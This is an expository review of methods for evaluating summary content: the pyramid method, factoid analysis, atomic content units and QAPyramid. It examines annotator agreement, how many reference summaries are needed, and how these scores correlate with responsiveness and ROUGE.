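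More references would reduce the effect of chance, but the weights would still measure what writers tend to include, which may not be what a particular reader needs. Passonneau and colleagues found in 2006 that heavy units tend to be more general than light ones. Summaries on one topic were supposed to describe treatments for osteoarthritis and the results of research on them. The unit "Exercise helps arthritis" had the maximum weight of 4. The finding that a type of knee surgery appeared to reduce pain, for unknown reasons, had a weight of 1, though a patient considering surgery would probably care more about it. General facts may appear more often because they take few words and give the reader necessary background.

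Organisers could instead ask people directly which facts matter. Evaluators of question-answering systems did this by having an assessor mark each piece of information as vital or merely acceptable. Nenkova and colleagues object that this classification is subjective and can differ between people. NIST similarly described importance as vague and "highly subjective" in its instructions for TAC 2011. Counting the writers who include a fact replaces one assessor's opinion with the independent choices of several people, though it doesn't make importance objective.

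### Are the writers equally able?

Every reference summary adds 1 to the weight of each fact it contains, so a careless writer has as much influence as a good one. Nenkova and colleagues explicitly assume that the writers are "equally capable, and good at the summarization task".

The method's scores suggest that the summaries differed in quality. On pyramids built from nine references, NIST's writers scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on Philippine Airlines, and between 0.74 and 0.89 on the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Writer D, who scored 0.83 on Lockerbie, dated a planned visit to Libya to 1988 instead of 1998.

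One poor writer has a limited effect on the weights. Facts that only this writer chose have a weight of 1, and an important fact that the writer missed loses only one point of weight. The organiser could give more weight to writers who score well against the others, but this would favour those who make conventional choices, whether or not they are better. Shared habits are a bigger problem. If all the writers have the same training and tend to include dates and casualty figures, these will have high weights however many summaries the organiser collects.

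### Are the units independent?

The score adds up the weights as though each unit were a separate fact, but many units depend on others. A summary can't say that López changed employers in March 1993 without also saying that he changed employers. A peer that gives the date therefore earns 6 + 3 = 9, and a peer that misses the move earns neither weight. Nenkova and Passonneau noticed that the dependent unit usually has the lower weight. They left these relationships out of the method, partly because treating units as independent made it easier to measure agreement between annotators.

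An ideal summary will normally include the main fact before its details, since the heavier unit usually comes first. But in 2006, one pyramid about the rescue at sea of a Cuban child, Elián González, had nine units of the maximum weight, and five of them could be understood only with the help of other units. A summary containing only four of those five, in any combination, would receive a perfect original score, although a reader might not understand it. NIST graded readability separately, but a sentence can be grammatical and still refer to events that the summary hasn't explained.

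Dependence between units also affects statistical tests. Nenkova and colleagues suggest comparing two systems unit by unit rather than by one score per topic. With 20 topics and 120 units in each pyramid, this would give 2,400 comparisons instead of 20. But if one system misses the López story altogether, it misses every unit connected with it, so the comparisons are not independent. A test that treated them as independent would find too many significant differences.

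### Can a procedure define a content unit?

The method has no formal definition of an SCU, beyond the rule that it is no bigger than a clause. Passonneau and Nenkova doubted that any definition could fix the right level of detail for every text, so they defined units by the procedure for finding them. Annotators therefore need no training in logic or grammar, but the units depend on which summaries they have. For example, the fact that an airline can't repay its debt may be one unit if all the references include it. The annotator has to split that unit in two if a new reference includes the debt but not the difficulty of repaying it.

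Two annotators can also divide the same summaries differently. When Passonneau and Nenkova separately annotated the four summaries about Philippine Airlines, one found 33 units and the other 37, mostly because they disagreed about when to split a unit. Such decisions can change the score. If an annotator splits one of the units of weight 4 in the worked example into units of weight 4 and 3, the average reference has about 12 units and the maximum weight rises from 30 to 33. The peer's modified score then rises from 0.40 to 0.45 if it expresses both new units, and falls to 0.36 if it expresses neither.

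For DUC 2006, Passonneau and colleagues rewrote the instructions with more rules about the size of units. They encouraged annotators to split units of weight 2 or more in certain circumstances, to merge units of weight 1 with others where possible, and to make any remaining units of weight 1 about as long as a simple clause with a subject, verb and object. They wanted to make peer summaries easier to annotate, but the rules also partly define a unit, which suggests that the original procedure left too much open for a large group of annotators.

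Zhang, Wan and colleagues (*QAPyramid*, 2024) still object that the size and content of units vary between annotators. They also point out that a summary receives no credit for a unit if it gets one detail wrong. A summary that said López had left GM for Ford would earn nothing for the unit of weight 6, the same as a summary that never mentioned him.

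## How reliable is the pyramid method, and how many reference summaries does it need?

Annotators who apply the same pyramid often disagree about which units a summary contains, but they usually give it similar scores. Estimates of how many reference summaries a pyramid needs range from about five to about 30. Five are probably enough to tell a clearly better summary from a clearly worse one, but reliably ranking summaries of similar quality takes many more, at least when they all summarise a single text.

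Researchers have tested building a pyramid and applying it to summaries separately. An annotation mistake affects only the summary being annotated, but a mistake in the pyramid affects every summary graded against it.

### Building a pyramid

Nenkova and Passonneau measured agreement on the first job by separately annotating the four summaries about Philippine Airlines. Because their two lists of units didn't match one to one, they treated each word in the summaries as an item and the unit that contained it as its label. They also gave partial credit for overlapping units, such as when one annotator split a unit that the other left whole.

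Calculated this way, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81. Nenkova and Passonneau had first removed differences over where a phrase began or ended, such as whether to include the word "which". Removing them is reasonable because they don't affect the meaning, but it raises the figure.

Passonneau and Nenkova report that, in the same exercise, they agreed on both the content and the weight of 21 of the 35 units in their final version. They had grouped phrases in incompatible ways in only two cases. A more typical difference was that one annotator left the year and month of the airline's shutdown in the same unit as the shutdown itself.

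These differences had little effect on the scores. The four summaries ranked in the same order under both annotations. Three scores changed by 0.03 or less, and writer J's summary scored 0.82 under one annotation and 0.74 under the other. Nenkova and Passonneau found no significant difference between the two sets, but a test on four summaries would detect only a very large difference.

The test was also easier than normal grading because each summary was graded against a pyramid built partly from that summary, so all of its content was bound to match some unit. J's summary scored 0.76 against the final version of this pyramid, but only 0.43 against one built from the other three summaries.

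Both annotators had designed the method, so their agreement may not be typical. DUC 2005 could not settle the matter, because the five people at Columbia University who built its 20 pyramids checked each other's work but built each pyramid only once. *Formal and functional assessment of the pyramid method for summary content evaluation* (2009) provides better evidence. It compared two independent sets of annotations of DUC 2003 data, each with its own pyramids and its own annotation of the peer summaries, and found that they ranked the systems in essentially the same order. This is the most relevant test for comparing systems, but it is weaker evidence about individual summaries.

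### Applying a pyramid

In DUC 2005, participants and other volunteers annotated 27 peer summaries for each of the 20 topics, 25 written by systems and two by people. The annotators had no training and little time. For six of the topics, two people each annotated all 27 summaries, so Nenkova and colleagues could compare their annotations.

An annotator has to decide whether the peer expresses each of the pyramid's units (about 90 to 170 for these topics) and how many times, since machine-written summaries tend to repeat themselves. Passonneau and colleagues report that alpha is between 0.41 and 0.59 if any difference in the count is treated as a complete disagreement. They preferred a version of alpha that gives partial credit, which the table uses. If one annotator finds a unit three times and the other finds it twice, this version counts a fifth of a disagreement.

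| Topic | Agreement on units (alpha) | Correlation between original scores | Correlation between modified scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 407 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 426 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 633 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 695 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Scores can agree more closely than the units behind them because different units can add up to the same total, as could also happen when NIST's assessors graded a summary twice. Correlation is also unaffected by consistent differences in generosity. Suppose a lenient annotator gives three summaries 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12, while a stricter one rejects loose paraphrases and gives them 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. The correlation is 1, although the stricter annotator's scores are a quarter lower. Such differences did no harm in DUC 2005 because each annotator graded every system's summary of a topic.

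The correlations are also high because they include the two human-written summaries of each topic. On average, these scored more than twice as high as the best system's summaries. Two annotators will nearly always agree that the human-written summaries are better, which raises the correlation even if the annotators disagree about the systems. For this reason, Nenkova and colleagues left human-written summaries out when they compared pyramid scores with other measures, but they kept them in here.

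The two topics with the highest agreement on units had the two lowest correlations between scores. With only six topics, this may be chance, but it gives no reason to think that agreement on units predicts agreement on scores. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed that researchers report agreement along with a separate check of how much the results would change with a different annotator. By that standard, an alpha of 0.49 may be good enough if the scores hardly change.

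This argument works for scores but not for the method's other use, which is to show developers what their systems leave out. Two annotators who disagree about which facts a summary contains will give the developer different lists of missing facts, even if their totals are similar.

Different annotators' scores for the same summary were not especially close. Over the 162 pairs of annotations, the average difference was 0.062 for the original score and 0.056 for the modified score. The best system's average modified score was 0.20, so a change of annotator could easily raise or lower a summary's score by a quarter. Averaging over 20 topics would reduce a random difference of 0.056 to about 0.012.

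The annotators differed most on topic 324, where one person's modified scores averaged 0.10 higher than the other's. One of the two was short of time and did not run the program that checked annotations for consistency. A third person annotated the same peers using a smaller pyramid, which left out the 39 units that appeared in only one reference. This annotator agreed fairly well about the units with one of the first two (alpha was 0.69) and less well with the other (0.56). Passonneau and colleagues took this as a sign that annotators can work just as well with a smaller pyramid, which would save a lot of reading. But the evidence comes from one person on one topic, and the correlations between modified scores, 0.73 and 0.77, were lower than for the full pyramid.

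### How scores settle as references are added

To find out how many references a pyramid needs, Nenkova and Passonneau took three topics from DUC 2003, each with four 100-word summaries, and asked students with strong verbal skills to write six more for each topic. This gave the researchers ten summaries per topic, so they could grade any one of them against pyramids built from one to nine of the others.

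With a single reference, a summary's score could change by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote the reference. One summary scored anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8.

Nenkova and Passonneau then looked at all 135 pairs of summaries on the same topic and asked how often a smaller pyramid would give the wrong verdict. They took the scores from nine references as correct and treated two summaries as equally informative if their scores differed by less than 0.06. A smaller pyramid could make three kinds of error:

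- **False difference:** the summaries are equal against nine references, but the smaller pyramid puts one ahead.
- **Missed difference:** one summary is better against nine references, but the smaller pyramid rates them as equal.
- **Reversal:** the smaller pyramid puts the worse summary ahead.

Suppose two summaries score 0.70 and 0.60 on a pyramid built from nine references. A smaller pyramid misses the difference if it gives them 0.66 and 0.63, and reverses it if it gives them 0.58 and 0.67.

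| References | False differences (among equal pairs) | Missed differences (among unequal pairs) | Reversals (among unequal pairs) | All errors (among all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

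Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that four or five references offered the best balance between stability and effort. With four, reversals had practically disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were missed differences, which they considered the mildest kind. When they ranked five summaries at a time, the average rank correlation with the nine-reference ranking was 0.41 for one reference and 0.87 for four.

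Five references were not always enough to ensure that the better of two summaries scored higher regardless of which references the pyramid used. For pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, this took an average of 5.5 references.

The error rates in the table are probably too low, because the smaller pyramids draw their references from the same nine summaries used to produce the score treated as correct. A pyramid built from eight references uses eight of those nine, so its results could hardly differ. Comparing it with a pyramid built from nine new summaries would have been a harder test.

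### What does a difference of 0.06 mean?

The threshold of 0.06 determines what counts as an error. Nenkova and Passonneau gave two reasons for it. First, a summary's score changed by about that much when they switched between their annotations of the Philippine Airlines summaries. Second, the pairs of summaries that never clearly separated as the pyramid grew had final scores less than 0.06 apart. Nenkova and colleagues later added evidence from DUC 2005, where two annotators' scores differed by about 0.06 on average.

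The average size of the differences between annotators is 0.06, but many are larger. If the differences follow a normal distribution, more than 40% exceed 0.06 and one in 20 exceeds about 0.15. J's score, for example, changed by 0.08 between the first two annotations. Since a change of annotator typically shifts a score by about 0.06, a gap of that size between two summaries is weak evidence that one is better. The comparison is fairer when the same person has annotated both summaries.

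The same gap in scores can also mean different things on different scales. The threshold came from the original scores of human-written summaries, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.89 with nine references. In DUC 2005, the systems' average modified scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.20, and the top 16 of the 25 systems were within 0.06 of each other.

### Why the factoid studies ask for more

Van Halteren and Teufel, who developed a similar method, arrived at a much higher number of references. In *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), they analysed 50 summaries of a single BBC report on the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They divided the summaries into factoids, which are usually smaller than SCUs. For example, they split a sentence about the police arresting a white Dutch man into five factoids: somebody arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect was white,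 Dutch and male. If every summary that mentioned the suspect's nationality had also mentioned his sex, the last two would have been one factoid.

Each summary was about 100 words long and contained between 32 and 55 factoids. The 50 summaries together contained 256 different factoids, and the total was still rising as van Halteren and Teufel added the last summaries. Only three factoids appeared in every summary, and together they conveyed only that Fortuyn was murdered. The BBC report did not contain 87 of the 256 factoids. Some of these were background knowledge and others were mistakes, such as the claim that the police had arrested the suspect at the scene.

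Nenkova and Passonneau saw the same growth on a smaller scale, with 34 to 40 units in four summaries and about 60 in ten. Part of the growth comes from splitting existing units. New content does not necessarily make the scores unstable, because a fact that first appears in the thirtieth summary has a weight of only 1.

A more serious problem was that the rankings depended heavily on the choice of reference. Van Halteren and Teufel ranked the 50 summaries by how well their factoids matched a single reference, then repeated this with other references. The average correlation between two such rankings was only 0.20, with values ranging from −0.51 to 0.85. They estimated that raising the correlation to about 0.90 would take 30 to 40 references.

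The writers' skill affected this estimate. Forty of the 50 writers were Dutch students writing in English, and the rest were researchers with native or near-native English. When van Halteren and Teufel used ten references at a time, the correlation was 0.74 for the researchers' summaries and between 0.55 and 0.63 for different sets of ten student summaries.

Their method of scoring also discarded useful information. They built one consensus summary from the factoids that appeared in at least 30% of the references, so a factoid in every reference counted no more than one that barely qualified. A year later, in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, Teufel and van Halteren weighted each factoid by the number of references that contained it, much as the pyramid method does. Their references were 20 summaries of an article about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. They repeatedly drew two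 samples of these references, ranked all 20 summaries and 16 machine-written ones against each sample, and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.76 with ten references in each sample and passed 0.9 with 19. They lowered their estimate of the number of references needed to between 20 and 30.

Unstable annotation is unlikely to explain why Teufel and van Halteren needed so many reference summaries. Kappa was 0.70 for deciding what the factoids were, and 0.86 and 0.87 for marking them in the summaries of the two articles. Nenkova and colleagues say the last two figures are higher than their own partly because Teufel and van Halteren counted a separate decision for every factoid in every sentence. This appears to be a misunderstanding caused by a slip in the factoid paper. The 3,060 decisions listed for the Kuwait article are exactly 153 factoids times 20 summaries, so the annotators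 seem to have made one decision per factoid for each summary, as in DUC 2005. More likely reasons for the higher figures are that the summaries were short and written by people, and that the annotators had developed the method themselves and written ten pages of guidelines for it.

### How good is the pyramid authors' reply?

Nenkova and colleagues replied that the two groups had answered different questions. They made up an example in which six systems are graded against two sets of references:

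| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 | System 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of references | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Second set of references | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The second ranking is the exact reverse of the first, so the rank correlation is −1. But no system's score has changed by more than 0.05, and all six scores are within 0.06 of each other both times. By Nenkova and colleagues' standard, the six systems are equally good both times, so the reversal is not a problem.

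The example shows that trivial changes can cause a low rank correlation, but not that they did so in the factoid studies. Nenkova and colleagues could have checked this by applying their own test to the factoid data and counting the reversals between summaries with clearly different scores, but they don't report doing so. Teufel and van Halteren say that with ten references the scores of individual summaries "vary wildly" and the ranking is almost random. That exaggerates, since a correlation of 0.76 is far from random, but their description suggests that some of the changes were larger than those in the example.

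Nenkova and colleagues' reply also omits a difference that would have helped their case. They compared each small pyramid with a fixed standard, while Teufel and van Halteren compared two samples that both contained error. If the errors in two rankings are independent, the correlation between the rankings is roughly the square of each one's correlation with a perfect ranking. Nenkova and Passonneau's figure of 0.87 for four references would then correspond to about 0.76, which is what Teufel and van Halteren found with ten. The number of references needed would then differ between the studies by roughly a factor of two or three rather than five. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because Nenkova and Passonneau's small pyramids shared references with their standard.

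The right number therefore depends on what the scores are for. Nenkova and Passonneau's results, which come from only three topics, suggest that about five references are enough to tell apart two short summaries that differ substantially. Someone who needs to know which of two similar summaries is better, or exactly which important facts a summary lacks, should use more. Teufel and van Halteren expected such feedback to become reliable only with 20 to 30 references. Writer A's summary of the Philippine Airlines articles also supports using more, since the importance of what it left out became clear only with nine references.

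### More references or more topics?

An organiser who only wants to compare systems can also add topics to average out errors from the choice of references. Teufel and van Halteren accepted that more texts might make up for fewer references when ranking systems, though not when grading a single summary.

The DUC organisers used seven references in 2005 because that year's summaries were 250 words long instead of 100 and covered about 30 articles instead of ten. The references also had less in common. On average, 60% of the units appeared in only one reference, compared with 40% in pyramids from 2003 that had at least as many references. Five references might therefore have been too few. But in 2006 the organisers used only four for summaries of the same length.

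The 2006 results separated the systems much better than the 2005 results did. Using a test that adjusts for the number of comparisons, Passonneau and colleagues found significant differences in 97 of the 231 pairs of systems (42%). In 2005, the same kind of test had found differences in only 15 of 300 pairs (5%), and 13 of those involved a single very weak system. Passonneau and colleagues attribute the improvement to better systems, clearer rules for building pyramids, more training and a second check of every annotation.

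The statistical analysis may also explain part of the contrast, because the 2006 analysis took account of each summary's responsiveness and readability scores, which can make differences between systems easier to detect. *Formal and functional assessment of the pyramid method for summary content evaluation* reports that the method's statistical power was more than sufficient and varied little between 2003, 2005 and 2006. The method still detected differences between systems when it used fewer references.

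Having too few topics would have been more misleading than having too few references. The average score on the easiest topic in 2006 was 0.357, more than five times the 0.065 on the hardest. On another hard topic, one of the four best summaries came from a system in the lowest-scoring group overall. More references for that topic would have made the summary's score more precise, but they could not have shown that the system usually did much worse.

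### Agreement with responsiveness and ROUGE

A score can be stable without measuring what readers value, so Nenkova and colleagues compared pyramid scores with the other measures from DUC 2005. Two NIST judges had separately graded every summary for responsiveness. The first judge for each topic was the person who had written the question. These are the correlations between the average scores of the 25 systems:

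| | Responsiveness, first judge | Responsiveness, second judge | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pyramid score | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Modified pyramid score | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | |
| Responsiveness, second judge | 0.83 | | |

The correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.83. If the judges were equally reliable and made independent errors, even a perfect measure of what they were both looking for would have a correlation of only about 0.91 with each judge's scores. The pyramid scores' correlations with the judges' scores come fairly close to that limit, especially for the second judge.

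ROUGE-2 came just as close, without anybody reading the summaries. It agreed with the person who had asked the question better than either pyramid score did. But Passonneau and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the correlations. With 25 systems, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.54 to 0.89, and for 0.90 from about 0.78 to 0.96. So the table can't show which measure is closest to the judges, or that the pyramid scores agree with the judges better than the judges agree with each other.

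Responsiveness is also a coarser measure than the pyramid score, and the two matched more clearly on the worst summaries than on the best. In 2006, summaries that received the lowest of five grades for content responsiveness had an average pyramid score of 0.125, significantly below the averages for the top three grades (0.202, 0.223 and 0.224). The differences among those three averages were not significant.

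Averaging over topics also hides how differently the pyramid method and word-matching treat individual summaries. In their earlier experiment with ten summaries per topic, Nenkova and Passonneau ranked five summaries of the same articles by the words they shared with the references, and again by pyramid score. The average rank correlation was 0.12 with one reference and never rose above 0.35, even with five. However, each ranking included only five summaries, the experiment covered only three topics, and people wrote all the summaries, which may differ less in content than those of good and bad systems. Van Halteren and Teufel ranked their 50 summaries by shared words and by factoids, and found a similarly weak correlation of 0.45. One summary rose from 42nd place to 4th when they counted words instead of factoids.

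## Do smaller, better-defined content units make judgements more reproducible?

Graders agree much more when they check a summary for small, separate facts than when they rate it as a whole. But making the facts even smaller and defining them more strictly has not clearly raised agreement further. Two people can still divide the same reference summary into different units, which affects the score.

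Two successors to the pyramid method are designed to remove the vagueness of the SCU. One uses atomic content units (ACUs), each an elementary fact from a single reference summary. The other, QAPyramid, uses question-answer pairs.

### Atomic content units

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Yixin Liu, Alexander Fabbri and colleagues introduced ACUs and used them to build RoSE, a large collection of human judgements. The method has two steps:

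1. A researcher takes each sentence of the reference and writes one unit for its main statement, then one for each further fact. These later units repeat only as much of the main statement as they need to make sense.
2. Crowd workers read a system's summary and mark each unit as present or absent. They also see the reference, for context.

The ACU score is the share of the reference's units that are present in the summary. For example, one reference described a football match in which the Arsenal goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Chelsea's Oscar. The researchers wrote nine units for it. Two of them, that Ospina "clashed with" Oscar and that he "clattered" him, describe the same collision. The unit stating that Oscar is Brazilian counts as much as the one about the referee's failure to award a penalty. A summary by BRIO, a summarisation model, scored 7/9 and one by GPT-3 scored 3/9.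 GPT-3's summary mentioned that Oscar had to leave the match but not that he left at half-time, so it got no credit for that unit.

RoSE covers 2,500 news articles and chat conversations, with about 21,800 units and 22,000 graded summaries. Three workers graded each of 14,000 summaries, and one worker graded each of the other 8,000. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for single units and 0.76 for whole summaries, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers.

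The workers had to pass a qualification test, which probably explains part of the improvement. But when workers from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5 for similarity to the reference, alpha was only 0.27. This is good evidence that the format also affects agreement.

These figures measure agreement on matching units, not on writing them. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues wrote all the units themselves. After some joint practice, one person was responsible for each reference. In a pilot, several people wrote units for the same references, and workers agreed about equally well whichever set they used, but the different sets might still give the same summary different scores. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues accept that writing units remains subjective, and say of atomic facts that "it can be impossible to provide a practical definition".

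They argue that this subjectivity should not bias comparisons because every system is scored on the same units, but it can do so on a single article. Suppose a reference says that a hurricane killed 34 people and ruined the coffee harvest. System A's summary mentions only the deaths, and system B's only the harvest. If the researcher writes one unit for each fact, both systems score 1/2. If the researcher splits the second fact into "the hurricane ruined a harvest" and "the harvest was coffee", B scores 2/3 and A scores 1/3. Such effects should mostly average out over many articles, unless the researcher habitually splits the kind of detail that one system tends to include.

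### Correcting for length

A system can raise its ACU score by writing more, so Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also define a normalised score:

normalised score = ACU score × e^min(0, (1 − L)/a)

L is the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference, and a is a constant that controls the penalty. A summary no longer than the reference is not penalized. For the news collection CNN/DailyMail, a = 2, so a summary twice as long as the reference keeps 61% of its score.

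The correction can change the ranking considerably. On CNN/DailyMail, GLOBAL had the lowest ACU score of 12 systems and wrote the shortest summaries, but rose to fifth after normalisation. GSum, whose summaries were about 40% longer, fell from second to fourth.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues set the parameter *a* separately for each collection so that the normalised score would no longer correlate with length. They used 2 for CNN/DailyMail, 5 for XSum (very short news summaries) and 0.5 for SamSum (conversations). A summary twice as long as its reference therefore keeps 61%, 82% or 14% of its score respectively, so normalised scores are not comparable between collections. The method also assumes that a longer summary is no better, although some readers would want the extra detail. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

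### How many articles does a comparison need?

RoSE has 500 articles in each test set, enough to show how sample size affects the chance of detecting a real difference. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of articles, tested each pair of systems for a significant difference in ACU scores, and counted how often they found one. They grouped the pairs by their difference in ROUGE-1 recall (the share of the reference's words that a summary contains), which they used as a stand-in for the true difference in quality.

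When systems were 1 to 2 points apart, 100 articles gave about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference, and 500 articles gave about a 50% chance. Samples of 50 to 100 articles, the typical size, reached the usual 80% target only when the systems were more than 5 points apart. Evaluations therefore still need many articles, even when matching is reliable.

### The same summaries under four protocols

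Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also had workers grade all 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles under three other protocols. Three workers scored each summary from 1 to 5. In the first protocol, they rated how good a summary each text seemed to be without seeing the article. In the second, they read the article and judged whether the summary covered all and only its important points. In the third, they judged how similar the summary's content was to the reference's.

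Alpha was 0.35 without the article, 0.22 with the article and 0.27 with the reference. Workers agreed most when they could not know what the summary should have said, so higher agreement is not evidence of a better judgement. The table gives the correlations between the systems' average scores:

| | No article | With the article | With the reference | Normalised ACU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the article | 0.93 | | | |
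| With the reference | −0.06 | −0.25 | | |
| Normalised ACU score | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.76 | |
| Summary length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

Reading the article hardly changed how the workers compared the systems. They favoured longer summaries either way. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues conclude that general preferences may have influenced the workers who read the article. Another explanation is that longer summaries covered more of the important points, and that workers could recognise an informative summary without the source. The correlations can't separate these explanations. They are also imprecise because there were only 12 systems. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.09 runs from about −0.63 to 0.51.

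A smaller comparison examined the individual preferences of four workers who had each graded about 20 articles. A worker's scores with the article had an average correlation of 0.40 with their own scores without it, but only 0.19 with other workers' scores for the same summaries. A worker's first impression therefore predicted their later scores better than the scores of others who had read the same article did. With so few workers, this result is only suggestive.

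The protocols also gave different results for GPT-3. GPT-3 and T0, another language model, wrote summaries from instructions alone, while BART and BRIO had been trained on the collection's reference summaries.

| | No article (1–5) | With the article (1–5) | With the reference (1–5) | ACU score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
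| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | | | 54.9 |

GPT-3 came first in both protocols that didn't use a reference summary and last in both that did. Length doesn't explain its lead over BART, since their summaries were equally long on average. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 partly on outputs that people rated highly, and Liu, Fabbri and colleagues warn that such models may be adapting to general preferences instead of the task.

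But workers liked the references least of all. An ACU score measures how much of the reference's content a summary contains, so if the reference's content was badly chosen, a system can lose points for choosing better content. BART and BRIO also had an advantage because they had learned what this collection's references usually mention. The ACU score is therefore more repeatable but measures something narrower, and its usefulness depends on the quality of the reference.

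### Turning a reference into questions and answers

Zhang and colleagues designed QAPyramid to give units a more definite form. They adopted an existing way of annotating sentences, called question-answer driven semantic role labelling (QA-SRL), which describes a sentence by asking who did what to whom, when and where. Each pair links one predicate, usually a verb, to one participant or circumstance. The procedure is as follows:

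1. Software finds the predicates in the reference, 7.6 on average.
2. For each predicate, a crowd worker writes up to five questions, with up to three answers each.
3. Two other workers check whether each question is valid and, if so, answer it themselves.
4. The researchers keep the pairs that both checkers accept. If a predicate has fewer than two, workers repeat the process.
5. Three workers judge whether a system's summary expresses or implies each pair, and the majority decides. The score is the share of pairs present.

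Zhang and colleagues applied this to the 500 CNN/DailyMail references in RoSE's test set and got 8,652 pairs, an average of 17 per reference, compared with 11 ACUs. They had to remove duplicates by hand, which affected about 10% of the data, and write pairs for about ten references whose sentences mostly lacked verbs.

Checkers agreed in 90.7% of cases, and both accepted the question in 89.7%. If both figures refer to validity, kappa is only about 0.13, because the checkers accepted nearly all the questions. As with the *Alice* statements, we can't tell from the high raw agreement whether they would reliably spot a bad question.

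Checking units is also a different task from writing them. In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (Roit, Klein and colleagues, 2019), trained workers independently wrote question-answer pairs for the same verbs. Comparing their answers gave an F1 of 79.8, meaning that about 80% of one worker's answers matched one of the other's. This is better evidence of reproducible units than any reported for ACUs.

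QAPyramid, however, uses one writer and two checkers, a design that Roit and colleagues had criticised because checkers can reject a bad question but cannot add a missing one. If QAPyramid's writer forgets to ask when something happened, the date may be left out of the score. Roit and colleagues estimated that an earlier dataset made this way contained about 70% of the answers it should have. When two people wrote question-answer pairs independently and a third merged them, the figure was about 95%, and agreement between merged sets rose to 84.1.

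Krippendorff's alpha for judging whether summaries expressed the pairs was 0.74, almost the same as for ACUs. The two studies used different workers and partly different systems, but there is no sign that the smaller units made matching more consistent.

Smaller units did make grading more expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.32 for each writing task and $0.17 for each check. If each task covered one predicate, a reference cost about $5. They also paid $0.20 for judging one predicate's pairs, so three judgements of a whole summary cost about $4.60. The equivalent for ACUs cost between $0.45 and $1.65, though researchers had spent about 150 hours writing the units. QAPyramid replaces that expert work with crowd work, but each new system adds to the cost of judging. Zhang and colleagues could afford to grade ten systems on only 50 of the 500 articles.

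### One sentence in three kinds of unit

A reference summary about a malaria vaccine ended with "Experts hail 'extraordinary achievement' for British firm that developed it." The ACUs and question-answer pairs below come from the two studies. The SCUs are invented, on the assumption that three of four writers mentioned the British firm's role and one mentioned the praise.

| SCUs and weights | ACUs | Question-answer pairs |
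|---|---|---|
| A British firm developed the vaccine (3) | British firm developed the vaccine | What developed something? British firm |
| | | What did something develop? It |
| Experts praised the achievement (1) | Experts hail "extraordinary achievement" | Who hails something? Experts |
| | Experts hail "extraordinary achievement" for British firm | What does someone hail? Extraordinary achievement |

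Three possible statements in a system's summary would earn these shares of the available credit:

| Statement | SCU weight | ACUs | Question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine took 30 years to develop | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| A British firm developed the vaccine | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Experts hailed an extraordinary achievement | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The first statement is close to what a real system wrote. Zhang and colleagues think it deserves some credit because the vaccine was developed, even if the summary doesn't say by whom. Partial credit of this kind was common, since for 21% of predicates a summary expressed some but not all of the pairs. But almost any summary about a new vaccine would imply that somebody developed it, and so would earn this point. The second and third statements also now get the same score, although in the example most writers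 included the firm's role and only one mentioned the praise.

Over the whole reference, the same system's summary scored 1/11 with ACUs and 10/16 with question-answer pairs. Zhang and colleagues picked this example from cases with a large gap, and partial credit explains only part of the gap. The summary said that the World Health Organisation could recommend the vaccine by October. The ACU graders rejected the statement that the vaccine could be available by then, while QAPyramid's graders accepted the corresponding pairs. QAPyramid's instructions encouraged graders to accept such implications, so dividing the sentence further did not settle what counted as the same fact.

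### Does making units smaller help?

Graders can agree substantially more when they judge clauses instead of whole summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods for judging faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what a summary says. Three people graded each of 120 long summaries as a whole, and three people judged every clause. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between graders fell from 14.0 for whole summaries to 7.8 for clauses, and for summaries of stories it fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

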